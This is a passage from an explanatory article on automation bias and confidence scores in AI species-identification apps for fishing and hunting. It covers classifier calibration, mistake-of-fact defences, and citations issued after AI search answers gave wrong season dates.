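# Automation bias and stated confidence scores in AI species identification for regulated fishing and hunting

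## How species apps give an answer and why people defer to it

Species identification apps name an animal from a photograph, often with a percentage beside the name. Anglers and hunters use them because fishing and hunting rules differ by species, so the identification determines whether a person may keep the animal and often how large it must be. Mistakes matter most with look-alike species, which people easily confuse but which may fall under different rules. These mistakes matter even more when users accept the app's answer despite other evidence, including what they can plainly see, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

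An angler on a Queensland reef might catch a reddish-brown snapper, photograph it, and see "Mangrove jack, 84%" on the phone. The fish could also be a red bass. Anglers may keep up to five mangrove jack of at least 35 cm under the Queensland Government's *Size and possession limits in tidal waters*, but red bass are no-take fish and must go back into the water immediately. Anglers often confuse the two on colour alone, according to the NSW Department of Primary Industries' *Mangrove Jack*, which distinguishes the red bass by a deep pit in front of each eye. The Australian Museum's *Mangrove Jack, Lutjanus argentimaculatus (Forsskål, 1775)* adds that the scale rows on a red bass's back rise at an angle, while those on a mangrove jack run roughly parallel to the line along its side. It also lists "Red Bass" as a common name for the mangrove jack, which probably adds to the confusion. Adult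 mangrove jack live on offshore reefs, so the place of capture doesn't show which species it is.

### From a photograph to a rule

The name and the number come from a classifier, a model that assigns an input, here a photograph, to one of a fixed list of categories. Software first shrinks the photograph to a standard grid of pixels and converts each pixel to numbers. The model passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Developers have tuned that arithmetic beforehand by running the model over thousands of labelled photographs and adjusting it to reduce its errors. The last layer produces one raw score for every species on the list, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the raw scores into shares that add up to one:

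p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))]

Here z(i) is the raw score for species i and n is the number of species on the list. Suppose the list has three fish, with raw scores of 4 for mangrove jack, 2 for red bass and 1 for golden snapper. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the shares are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The app displays the species with the largest share as its label and may show that share as a confidence score. The formula doesn't take into account how often the model is right, so the score need not equal the chance that the label is correct. Because the shares cover only the listed species, the app will give a fish that isn't on the list one of the listed names unless the developers have built in a way for it to decline to answer.

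Some apps may instead send the photograph to a general-purpose model that handles both images and text, and ask it for a species and a percentage. The model then generates the percentage as text, without calculating it over a list of species.

An ordinary classifier can be small. *Lightweight Fish Classification Model for Sustainable Marine Management* (2024) describes one for Indonesian fishing vessels, which often carry little computing power. Its developers cut down an existing compact network, trained it on 37,462 fish images and reported accuracy of up to 97%, both in naming the species and in recommending whether the catch was consumable. That figure measures performance over many photographs, unlike the score an app shows beside a single one. Small models can also run on a phone. iDfish, a commercial Australian app, does its photo recognition on the device, without a connection.

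Once the species has been identified, the app or the user looks up its size limit, bag limit and any closure in a table of rules. These rules can also depend on place and date. A black jewfish must measure at least 75 cm on Queensland's east coast but 60 cm in the Gulf of Carpentaria, and the state closes its coral reef fin fish to anglers for two five-day periods each October and November. In *QLD Fishing 2.0 Recreational Fishing App*, Veris, the company behind the state's app, explains that staff maintain the rules in one central store, each phone copies them when they change, and anglers find them through a text search by species or by tapping a location on a map.

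Commercial apps tend to bring identification and rules closer together. The result card in Fish Agent's *Identify a fish* shows a colour-coded confidence gauge, with size and legal limits further down. In *Snap a photo, know your fish*, Gillscan promises to go from photograph to "legal keeper" in three taps. This is convenient, but looking up the rules does not correct a misidentification. If the classifier labels a red bass as a mangrove jack, the angler gets accurate, up-to-date rules for the wrong species.

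### Queensland's official app

Queensland launched its current app, Qld Fishing 2.0, in October 2020. The fisheries minister, Mark Furner, said in the Queensland Government's *New recreational fishing app ready to download* (2020) that the app could identify 20 common species "with a high level of accuracy". He gave no accuracy figure, but promised that recognition would keep improving and the number of species would keep growing as users sent in photographs. Twenty species is a small share of those in Queensland waters, which Veris numbers in the hundreds. Veris also calls image recognition the app's most challenging feature.

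The Queensland Government's *Qld Fishing 2.0 app gets an upgrade* (2024) reports that by July 2024 people had downloaded the app 180,000 times and the department had retrained the model on users' photographs for 10 species. The number of species the model is trained to identify seems not to have grown. *Help and support with the Qld Fishing 2.0 app* still gives 20 and warns that the app will sometimes fail to identify a fish accurately.

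According to the same help page, the identification tool, "Which fish is this?", is the only function that needs an internet connection. The rules, maps and species information all work offline. For weak or patchy reception, the page recommends switching the phone to flight mode, which keeps the rules available but disables the identifier. An angler on a reef may therefore have the correct limits for both mangrove jack and red bass but no automated help in telling which fish they have caught.

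The Queensland Government has promoted the app both as a source of fishing rules and as a way to identify fish. In its *Reel in app to tackle fishing rules* (2021), Furner said that using the app "ensures recreational fishers have all the information they need". He was comparing its rules with out-of-date internet search results, not describing photo recognition, though the statement lists "cutting edge fish recognition technology" among the app's functions. In the government's *Important milestone for Qld Fishing 2.0 app* (2023), he credited it with identifying "a multitude of different species". The government's *Protected and no-take species* refers anglers who are unsure of their catch to the app and an identification web page.

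The Queensland Government's *Qld Fishing 2.0 app disclaimer and privacy statement*, by contrast, presents the app's information as a guide only. It offers no warranty that the information is correct, reliable or current, disclaims liability even for negligence, and leaves users responsible for keeping up with changes in the law. These terms are not unusual for a government app, but an angler who read them would have a different idea of how far to rely on the app than one who read the minister's comments, and presumably more people have seen the minister's comments.

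The state's public descriptions of the tool don't mention a percentage or a runner-up species. Angelradar's *What fish is this?*, a commercial identifier, shows up to three possible species, with a percentage that the site describes as the model's estimate. In its instructions, Angelradar warns that "A high number is not proof" and tells users to compare the other suggestions and verify protection status with an official source or a qualified person. In the reef example, this kind of display would put "red bass, 11%" under the top label, which would at least give the angler the name of the fish to rule out.

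### Automation bias and its two errors

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. As automation took over more of the flying, pilots went from controlling the aircraft to monitoring the system that controlled it, a task people turned out to do poorly. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA, began to study how people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing evidence. They divided the resulting errors into two kinds. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong output without checking it or despite contrary evidence, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

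Skitka, in *Automation*, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights in which they used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. For six other events, the aid recommended an action that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of those six recommendations, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

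The students underrated the aid, so blind faith does not explain this. They guessed that about 82% of its directives were correct, when 94% were. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it, but the aid also caused errors that the unaided group hardly made.

An angler makes an error of commission by keeping a red bass because the screen reads "mangrove jack", even though the pit in front of the fish's eye is in full view. An error of omission is harder to notice. Queensland's help page warns that rule changes may reach the app's map late, and that some local council bylaws do not appear in it at all. An angler who assumes fishing is allowed because the screen shows no restriction has made an error of omission, even if the app identified the species correctly.

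### Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is a tendency, and whether it does damage in a given case depends on whether the app's output was right. Researchers use separate terms to describe these cases. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, as when the app labels a red bass "mangrove jack" and the angler keeps it. Under-reliance means rejecting a right output, as when the app correctly displays "red bass" but the angler is sure from the colour that the fish is a jack and keeps it. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. An angler does this by accepting a correct "mangrove jack" label and measuring the fish, or by seeing the pit on a red bass, overruling the same label and letting the fish go.

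People can over-rely on an app without being biased. Someone who has never seen either fish and does not know about the pit has no evidence to weigh against the app's label. Accepting the label may be their best guess, though it will sometimes be wrong. Automation bias is the narrower case in which the person had other evidence available and gave it too little weight.

### Why people defer

One proposed cause is the effort of checking. People tend to choose the option that takes less mental effort, and reading a label is easier than turning over a wet, struggling fish to inspect its scale rows. Apps promote this convenience. Gillscan advertises "quick, glanceable verdicts", and iDfish offers identification and rules in under 60 seconds. But the effort of checking cannot fully explain why people defer. Skitka's students needed only to glance at another quarter of the same screen, and most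 still followed wrong directives. They were also busy with the joystick, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention the central role. An angler holding a rod on a moving deck is probably short of attention too, although these experiments did not involve fishing.

Perceived authority is another reason people defer to an app. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues note that people who are unsure hesitate or rephrase, while AI output usually lacks these signs, so people may read confidence into it. They add that the public often imagines AI as drawing on all human knowledge. Their own experiment only partly supports this account. They asked 295 people recruited online to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic, and gave them guidance that was wrong half the time and labelled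 as coming from either an AI or other humans. Participants agreed with the AI guidance on 48.4 faces on average and with the human guidance on 46.9, a difference too small to count as evidence. The AI label mattered in a narrower way, as people who received AI guidance were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones if they had more positive attitudes towards AI. An official fishing app also carries the authority of the body that writes the rules, which a face-judging task cannot capture.

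The third cause, diffusion of responsibility, is the feeling that checking is now partly the machine's job. In Skitka's first experiment, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility also followed more of its wrong directives, with a correlation of 0.66. They answered that question after the flights, so some may have been rationalising their behaviour. A second experiment, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, tested whether another person would help. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as individuals did, so having a friend in the boat may not make an angler more likely to catch a wrong label.

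That second experiment also tested ways to reduce these errors. For half the crews, the aid added the word "Verify" to each directive, much as fishing apps ask users to confirm the species, but this had no measurable effect. Instructing crews to verify every directive did not reliably help either. Explaining the two errors to students beforehand reduced errors of commission from 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but did not change errors of omission. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The experiment is consistent with this, since students who were given the explanation still followed more than two of every six wrong directives.

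## Working out what a wrong label would cost

A wrong label leads to an offence only when the real species has stricter rules than the one on the screen. If an app mixes up two fish that an angler may keep at the same size, the angler has the wrong name but has broken no rule. If it labels a red bass "mangrove jack" and the angler keeps the fish, the angler has taken a no-take species. The legal consequences depend partly on whether the law excuses an honest mistake, which varies by country and by whether the mistake was about the fish or about the rules.

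### Strict liability and its defences

Most fishing and hunting offences are strict liability offences. The prosecution has to prove that the angler kept a red bass, for example, but not that the angler knew what it was or meant to break a rule. Australia's Attorney-General's Department defines strict liability as liability without proof of fault, but with a defence of reasonable mistake of fact. Canadian courts also allow a defence, and use the term "absolute liability" for offences where proof of the act is enough to convict.

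Section 78.6 of Canada's *Fisheries Act* (1985) contains two such defences. A court may not convict people who show that they "exercised all due diligence to prevent the commission of the offence" or that they "reasonably and honestly believed in the existence of facts" that would have made their conduct innocent. Due diligence concerns the steps a person took, such as checking a fish against a guide before putting it in the icebox, while the second defence concerns what the person believed and whether there were good grounds for believing it. The accused has to establish either defence, and Nova Scotia courts have approached it in a fisheries case by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances.

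A reasonable belief can rest on someone else's work. In *R v. Patey*, a Canadian case, fisheries guardians found an angler with two salmon whose tags could be removed and reused. The angler's son testified that he had put drinking straws into the locking mechanism without his father's knowledge. The court accepted that the father honestly believed his son had attached the tags properly, and it considered their relationship in judging whether that belief was reasonable. If an angler relied on an app, a court would presumably also consider why the angler trusted it.

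Western Australia's Criminal Code has a similar defence in section 24, for people who act under an "honest and reasonable, but mistaken, belief" about the state of things. A court treats them as if the belief had been true. Queensland's section is identical for practical purposes, as Justice McHugh noted in the High Court of Australia's *Ostrowski v Palmer* (2004), so that section might help the angler with the red bass. Other legislation can exclude the defence for particular offences, and the defence works only if the act would have been legal had the belief been true. It wouldn't help an angler who mistakes a 30 cm red bass for a mangrove jack, because a jack of that size is too small to keep.

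Australia's federal offences come under a separate code, which adds a condition to the defence. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *9.2 Mistake of fact (strict liability)*, the person must have considered whether the relevant facts existed, and then made a reasonable mistake about them. Someone who puts a fish in the icebox without wondering what it is does not meet that condition. That person's defence would probably fail under state law too, since not knowing what a fish is differs from believing it to be something else. Community News' *WA Fisheries man fined for significantly undersized fish* describes a man who had pleaded guilty to taking 18 undersized fish and told a court near Perth that he knew neither the names of his fish nor the rules.

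American law is less uniform. The Migratory Bird Treaty Act, which covers most native birds, including ducks and snipe, comes close to absolute liability for hunters, because federal courts have generally not required proof that the hunter knew the bird was off limits. The ordinary offence is a misdemeanour, punishable by up to six months in jail and a $15,000 fine. In 1998 Congress limited liability for hunting over bait to hunters who knew or had reason to know about the bait, but it added nothing similar for hunters who misidentify a bird.

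The Lacey Act usually applies later, when someone transports, sells or acquires wildlife that they or someone else took illegally. It covers people who "in the exercise of due care should know" that the taking was illegal. Due care is the care a reasonably prudent person would take in the same circumstances, and Congress expected more of people with more knowledge and responsibility. A charter captain would have to do more than a tourist on a first trip. But a careful person who avoids liability under the Lacey Act may still have committed the original state offence of keeping the fish, depending on how that state treats mistakes.

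### Mistakes about the animal and mistakes about the rules

Courts are much less forgiving when people get the rules wrong. *Ostrowski v Palmer* is an example in which the fisheries department itself caused the mistake. In November 1998 Jeffrey Palmer, a commercial rock lobster fisher, asked the department's Fremantle office for the season's regulations. The office had no copies to give out, so a staff member photocopied its own set. That set did not include regulation 34, which closed the waters around Quobba Point to commercial lobster fishers. Palmer put his pots there the following February.

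The magistrate accepted Palmer's account but convicted him, imposing a $500 penalty, a mandatory further penalty of $27,600 and $2,000 in costs. A state appeal court overturned the conviction, but the High Court of Australia restored it. Palmer knew that he was fishing for lobster and where he was fishing. His only mistake was thinking that no law forbade it, and section 24 does not cover mistakes about the law, whoever causes them.

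Chief Justice Gleeson and Justice Kirby added that Palmer might have had a defence if a navigational error had led him to think he was somewhere else. Justice McHugh compared him with another lobster fisher, Stanton, who successfully defended a charge of selling undersized lobsters because he reasonably believed they were big enough. Stanton would have had no defence if he had known their true size but been wrong about the legal minimum. Canadian law draws the same distinction. Mondaq's *A primer on fisheries offences* explains that due diligence is a defence to a fisheries offence there, but ignorance of the law is not.

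A wrong species label and a wrong size limit in an app have different legal consequences for the user. An angler who keeps a red bass because the app called it a mangrove jack has made a mistake of fact, which may be excusable. If the angler identifies the red bass correctly but keeps it because the app wrongly lists it as legal, the mistake is one of law. When an app goes straight from a photograph to a wrong verdict of "legal keeper", the user can't easily tell whether the error was in the identification or the rule, although a defence may depend on it.

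### Citations after AI answers about the rules

The documented citations involving AI all concern mistakes about the rules. The hunters had read AI-generated text about season dates or permits, and none of the cases involved a photograph, classifier or confidence score.

In 2025, wardens in southeast Idaho caught a waterfowl hunter out a day early, and he told them he had found the opening date online. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Ain't nothing like the real thing* (2025), the wardens found that his search produced an AI answer based on a failed proposal. Idaho Fish and Game, the state wildlife agency, looked for other errors and found an answer about an Idaho river that gave the rules for a similarly named river in Arkansas. In *Artificial Intelligence Fools Hunters Into Shooting Ducks On The Wrong Day* (Heinz, 2025), agency spokesman Roger Phillips said officers had issued "a few"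 such citations that autumn. The wrong duck dates had come up at commission meetings before the agency settled on different ones.

Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho Fish and Game warns AI search results may get hunters in trouble* reports that Phillips did not think the problem was widespread, but said hunters misled by AI would still get citations. In Outdoor Life's *'AI Told Me Duck Season Was Open'*, he compared blaming AI to telling an officer that a friend had given the wrong trout limit. He also admitted that he couldn't be sure the early duck hunter had made an honest mistake. That doubt applies whenever the AI story comes from the person facing the fine, although in this case the wardens reproduced the wrong answer.

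Wyoming issued a warning within about a week of Idaho's. The Wyoming Game and Fish Department's *AI-generated information can be inaccurate* explains that some AI answers had treated failed bills on the legislature's website as current law. The department's law enforcement supervisor, Aaron Kerr, warned that people who break the published rules risk fines, jail or suspension of their hunting and fishing privileges. The department knew of no citations at that point. A member of the public had alerted it after seeing a badly wrong AI summary of the regulations pinned to a local bulletin board, where it could have misled people who had never used AI. Officials in Illinois and Maine have issued similar warnings. In eastern Washington, a wildlife police captain told The Spokesman-Review that he knew of no AI cases, but that people had blamed bad search results and social media posts before AI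 answers existed.

The most detailed case is from Kodiak, Alaska, in September 2026. A resident searched Google for "Alaska snipe season", and the AI overview at the top of the results gave an opening date of 1 September. She shot three Wilson's snipe that month. The date was right for some parts of Alaska, but Kodiak's season opened on 8 October. *Woman Calls Police on Herself* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she became suspicious when she learned the October date, and turned herself in to a state wildlife officer.

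The officer ran a similar search and got similar results, but he still cited her. In his affidavit, he noted that more research would have shown her the correct rule. A spokesman for Alaska's Department of Public Safety said he expected more such cases (Brooks, 2026, *Misleading Google AI instructions cause Kodiak woman to be cited*). Her story is unusually easy to believe because she reported herself and the officer could reproduce the error. Neither fact excused her, which fits the way courts treat mistakes about the law.

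People have made the same kind of mistake with printed rules. In the Yukon case *R. v. Gignac* (2023), a hunter who had thoroughly researched his trip misread the manual, fired twice and killed two sheep. The prosecution asked for a C$5,000 fine, about a sixth of his household's annual income. The judge thought he deserved significant credit for reporting himself and wasting no meat, but considered deterring others the main purpose of the sentence.

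No published report seems to describe an officer citing someone after a photo app named the wrong species. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because many anglers never meet an officer, and an officer who finds a protected fish in an icebox has no particular need to record why the angler thought it was legal.

### Misidentified animals without AI

Hunters often misidentify animals even without an app. In May 2026 an Alaska wildlife trooper cited an Arizona hunter for killing a brown bear on Kupreanof Island. He had mistaken it for a black bear, and lacked the tag, permit and guide he needed to hunt a brown bear. It was the second such case involving a non-resident in the area in roughly a year, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *Non-resident hunter cited after mistaking brown bear for black bear*. Like the mangrove jack and the red bass, the two bears look alike but have very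 different rules.

In another bear case, a Wyoming court ordered a hunter to pay $10,000 in restitution after he told his son to shoot a grizzly that he thought was a black bear, according to Wyoming Public Media (2023). In British Columbia, a bowhunter pleaded guilty to killing a female grizzly in 2016. The court fined him C$1 and ordered him to give C$8,000 to a conservation fund and take a hunter-training course, according to Richmond News' *Mistaken identity ends grizzly's life*. He misidentified the bear even though he had apparently watched it for at least 15 minutes before shooting, a conservation officer said in CTV News' *B.C. hunter fined for mistakenly killing grizzly bear near Powell Lake* (2018).

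Before shooting a bear, an Idaho hunter asked state wildlife officials to identify it, and they told him it was a black bear, according to Mahoning Matters' *Hunter shoots 'black bear,' then realizes he's made a big mistake*. It was a young male grizzly. Killing a grizzly can bring a $50,000 fine and up to a year in jail under federal law, but the state did not cite him because its own staff had made the same mistake. Outdoor Life's *Idaho Hunter Avoids Charges for Killing Grizzly* adds that officials also pointed to the location, a part of Idaho where grizzlies aren't known to live.

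This is the closest known parallel to an angler who relies on an app. The hunter relied on someone else's wrong identification and was not punished. But the identification came from the agency that enforces the rules, and that agency, not a court, decided not to punish him. Someone who asked a commercial app could not expect the same treatment.

### Could checking an app count as due care?

No court appears to have ruled on this. Few cases would raise it, because many people pay their fine or plead guilty. In Canada, fisheries officers can issue tickets for some offences. Paying the ticket counts as a guilty plea, so a person who pays never gets to argue due diligence.

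An angler whose app mislabelled a fish would have some arguments that the Kodiak hunter lacked. The mistake would be one of fact, and using the app would help show that the angler had considered what the fish was, as Australia's federal code requires. If the app came from the government, the angler could add that the same government recommends it, as Queensland's does.

The prosecution would have a good reply, because Canada's statute requires *all* due diligence and the angler had the fish in hand, with the pit in front of its eye in plain view. Queensland's disclaimer describes its app as only a guide, and an angler who had accepted those terms would find it awkward to claim that the app settled the matter. The Kodiak officer's remark about further research suggests how enforcement staff might view someone who stopped at the first answer.

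A confidence score could help either the angler or the prosecutor. A screen showing only "mangrove jack, 99%" would make the angler's belief look more reasonable. If the screen had also listed red bass as a possibility, the prosecutor could fairly ask why the angler didn't look for the pit. An app check probably helps the angler most as one of several steps, and least when it replaces an easy look at the fish. Until a court rules, an angler would be unwise to count on an app check as a defence.

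### The action threshold

Since the law offers uncertain protection, the angler needs a way to decide when a label is good enough to act on. One way is to compare the average loss from keeping the fish with that from releasing it. Let p be the probability that the fish is the legal species, L_K the loss from keeping a protected fish, and L_R the loss from releasing a legal one.

Keeping the fish is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p) × L_K on average. Releasing it is a mistake with probability p, so it costs p × L_R on average. Keeping is cheaper when

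(1 − p) × L_K < p × L_R

Adding p × L_K to both sides gives L_K < p × (L_K + L_R). The angler should therefore keep the fish if

p > L_K / (L_K + L_R)

The action threshold is the probability of being right above which acting on the label costs less on average than not acting. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping a protected fish costs $1,000 and releasing a legal one costs $50. The threshold is then 1,000 / (1,000 + 50), or 95.2%. If the angler's true chance of being right is 84%, keeping the fish costs $160 on average and releasing it costs $42, so releasing it is the better choice.

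The percentage on the screen may differ from p, the probability that the fish is legal to keep, which can be higher than the probability that the label is right. If the shares in the earlier three-fish example were accurate and the angler could also keep a golden snapper of that size, the chance of having a legal fish would be about 89% rather than 84%, still below the threshold.

Only the ratio of the two losses matters. In the example, a wrong keep costs 20 times as much as a wrong release, so the odds that the fish is legal have to be better than 20 to 1. The threshold rises quickly as that ratio grows:

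| Loss from taking a protected animal | Loss from letting a legal one go | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $50 | 80.0% |
| $1,000 | $50 | 95.2% |
| $5,000 | $50 | 99.0% |
| $10,000 | $50 | 99.5% |
| $10,000 | $2,000 | 83.3% |

The last row might describe a hunter on an expensive trip who has one chance at a bear. Letting a legal animal go is now a much greater loss, so the threshold falls even though the penalty is large.

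Choosing a figure for L_K is harder than doing the arithmetic. A fisheries ticket in Canada cannot exceed C$1,000, but a court can also suspend or cancel a licence. Commercial operators who break the rules on purpose can lose far more. A charter company and two guides who let guests keep protected yelloweye rockfish paid a total of C$22,000 in fines and lost eight rods and reels and two crab traps, according to newswire.ca's *Court fines fishing charter company and guides for harvesting threatened rockfish species*. That case did not involve a mistake, so it is a poor guide to what an angler would pay for an honest misidentification.

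The loss also depends on whether the angler counts harm to the fish population as well as the likely fine. If the fine is $1,000 and the chance of meeting an officer is one in 20, the expected fine is only $50. An angler who cared about nothing else would have a threshold of 50%, and would keep a fish that was nearly as likely as not to be protected. This reasoning is legally as well as morally flawed, because someone who knowingly takes that chance will struggle to show an honest and reasonable belief that the fish was legal, and so gives up the defence that might have reduced the loss.

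### When release is not cheap, and when it is not possible

For most anglers, releasing a legal fish by mistake is a less serious error than keeping a protected one. They lose a meal and perhaps some pride, and they may catch another fish the same afternoon. A protected fish that is released alive can still breed.

That last benefit disappears if the fish dies after release. Fish from deep water are especially at risk, because the gas in their swim bladders expands as they come up. To see how much this matters, split L_K into a legal penalty F and a harm to the population C, and let d be the chance that a protected fish dies after release. Releasing the fish now avoids all of F but only part of C, and the threshold becomes

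[F + (1 − d) × C] / [F + (1 − d) × C + L_R]

If F is $600, C is $400 and L_R is still $50, the threshold is 95.2% when every released fish survives. It drops only to 92.3% when every one dies, because the penalty still applies. Poor survival would matter far more to someone who faced no penalty. If F were zero and every released fish died, the threshold would fall to zero, because releasing the fish would only waste it. An angler can't simply act on this calculation, however. Someone who recognises a red bass and keeps it because it looks half dead cannot plead a mistake of fact.

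An angler can land a fish, examine its face, count its scale rows and release it if the first identification was wrong, as long as they act quickly. A hunter has to meet the threshold before firing, usually with a worse view, and can examine the animal properly only after it is dead. In the Idaho case where officials had misidentified the bear, the hunter recognised it as a grizzly at the scene after he had shot it, according to Idaho Fish and Game's *Grizzly bear mistakenly shot and killed by a hunter in Unit 6*. Idaho Fish and Game also reports that a Montana hunter who killed a grizzly near the Canadian border identified it correctly once he reached it. A photo app would probably have done better at that range too, but the bear was already dead, so the answer could only help the hunter decide whom to call.

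## Reading the confidence percentage

The action threshold, 95.2% in the earlier example, is a probability that the identification is right. An app's confidence score looks like the same kind of number, but an angler can compare the two only if labels shown at 95% are right about 95% of the time. With many classifiers they aren't, and scores that match the app's accuracy on the developers' own photographs may not match it on photographs from a particular reef.

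### From raw scores to percentages

In the earlier three-fish example, the softmax formula turned raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 for mangrove jack, red bass and golden snapper into shares of 84%, 11% and 4%. These percentages depend only on the gaps between the raw scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would leave the percentages unchanged.

Widening the gaps between the raw scores does change the shares. If the raw scores were 8, 4 and 2, the shares would be 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%. A model that doubled all its raw scores in this way would keep the same ranking and be right just as often, but the result on the screen would look far more certain.

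Training determines the size of the gaps between species' scores, because it pushes up the correct species' share on each labelled photograph. Even after the model names nearly all of those photographs correctly, wider gaps still improve its training results, so the shares drift towards 100%. The model makes more mistakes on new photographs, but the gaps stay wide. Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues (2023) note in *Beyond accuracy* that models trained in the usual way are often overconfident, with confidence scores higher than their accuracy. Villon, Mouillot and colleagues (2020) built a network to identify 20 species of coral reef fish. In *A new method to control error rates in automated species identification*, they warn that such networks often give a score above 0.9 even when they are wrong.

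### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy: of the labels a calibrated classifier gives at 90%, about 90% are right. A single fish can't show whether a classifier is calibrated, because its label is simply right or wrong. Testers therefore sort many photographs into ranges of scores, or bins, and compare the average score in each bin with the percentage of labels that were right. An invented test of 1,000 photographs might give these results:

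| Score on screen | Photographs | Average score | Labels that were right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 200 | 82% | 70% | 12 points |
| 90–100% | 700 | 97% | 90% | 7 points |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the photographs:

ECE = Σ (photographs in bin / all photographs) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

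Here that is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.7 × 7, or 7.8 percentage points. An angler who kept a fish because this app showed 97%, which is above 95.2%, would be making a mistake, since labels in that bin are right only 90% of the time.

Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each confidence bin by the number of images in it, so the fullest bin dominates the result. *HIDANet*, a system that sorts shrimp larvae by growth stage, had an ECE of 2.7 points on 578 test images. Of these, 536 fell in the top bin, and the model labelled every one correctly. In the 70–80% bin, the average score was 74% but the accuracy was 91%. This gap of nearly 17 points hardly affected the total because the bin held just 11 images. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) avoids nearly empty bins by giving every bin the same number of images.

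Villon and colleagues object that wide bins group many different high scores together. This matters to an angler because a 90–100% bin includes thresholds of both 95.2% and 99%. Even if average confidence matches accuracy across the whole bin, labels at 96% may not be right 96% of the time.

A calibrated classifier can also be useless. If 60% of the fish on a reef were mangrove jack, an app that showed "mangrove jack, 60%" for every photograph would be perfectly calibrated but would give the angler no information about the particular fish in hand. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses a constant classifier of this kind to distinguish calibration from accuracy.

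### Temperature scaling

Developers can often improve calibration without retraining the model. In temperature scaling, they divide every raw score by the same number, the temperature T, before applying the softmax:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + … + exp(z(n)/T)]

A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and lowers the top score. A temperature below 1 does the opposite. For the three fish:

| Temperature | Mangrove jack | Red bass | Golden snapper |
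|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |

To choose T, developers run the model on labelled photographs that they kept out of training and pick the value that makes the confidence scores match the model's accuracy most closely. Changing T doesn't change the top label, so accuracy stays the same.

Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling in 2017, when researchers were finding that deep networks classified images more accurately than older methods but gave less trustworthy confidence scores. Newer models can give scores that are too low. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) describes a plant community classifier whose raw scores had this problem. A temperature of 0.5 cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 38.7 points to 6.5.

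### How well calibrated recent wildlife classifiers are

Most of the recent measurements come from camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, and from sound recorders. Comparable figures for fishing apps are hard to find.

Dussert and colleagues trained five network designs on European camera-trap images and tested them on images from the Pyrenees, the Alps and Portugal. On the Portuguese images, ECE ranged from 2.4 points for the best design to 34.3 for MobileNet, a small network meant for devices with little computing power. Apps that run on a phone may therefore show unreliable confidence scores, although a well-chosen temperature might make a small network's scores much better. The models were generally overconfident, and a single temperature shared across the three sites reduced ECE by 38% on average. But the researchers chose that temperature using labels from those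 sites, so the gain at a new site could be smaller.

In *DeepForestVisionV2*, Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues (2026) found underconfidence instead. Their classifier for African forest animals had an ECE of 17 points on videos from Uganda, and over most of the score range its labels were right more often than its scores implied. They trained it with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct species slightly below 100%, and it averages its scores across video frames. Either could lower the scores. An angler who applied a 95.2% threshold to scores like these would release many legal fish.

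The same model can also be well calibrated in one place and badly calibrated in another. Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, compared four models on eight sets of recordings. The expected calibration error (ECE) of one model, Perch v2, ranged from 1.4 percentage points on one set to 22.5 on another. When the researchers pooled the recordings, it was 0.9, lower than on any single set. A developer who published only the pooled figure would hide a serious problem from some users.

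Corrections don't always transfer between places either. Schwinger and colleagues fitted a temperature on one set of recordings and applied it to the others. On one of those sets, another model went from about one point of underconfidence to about 12 points. They got much better results when they used ten minutes of labelled recordings from each location to fit a temperature and an upward or downward shift for each species. This improved nearly every combination of model and location. A fishing app could do something similar with expert-checked photographs from the waters where people use it.

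Some AI models give their confidence in words such as "medium", which an angler can't compare with a threshold of 95.2%. *Is conservation AI ready?* tested one such model on 10,000 images of Colombian vertebrates. The model reported "medium" confidence for 83.6% of its answers, but it named the exact species in only 9.5% of the images, and in 4.0% of those showing fish. The researchers deliberately spread the images over hundreds of genera, which made the test harder than identifying a typical day's catch.

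### What BirdNET's developers say about its scores

The clearest guidance on reading confidence scores is for BirdNET, a free program that identifies more than 6,000 species, mostly birds, by sound. Wood and Kahl (2024), who helped create BirdNET, explain in *Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs* that its scores are "unitless" and are not probabilities, although they resemble them. A higher score generally means a label is more likely to be right, but how much more likely depends on the species.

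Symes, Sugai and colleagues (2024), in *Acoustic analysis with BirdNET and (almost) no coding*, report that BirdNET may identify some species correctly at a score of 0.25, while for others it is rarely right below 0.99. They describe how to turn the scores for one species into probabilities. The user takes a sample of clips across the range of scores, listens to each and marks the label right or wrong. A statistics program then fits a curve, called a logistic regression, to the results:

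probability that the label is right = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a + b × score))]

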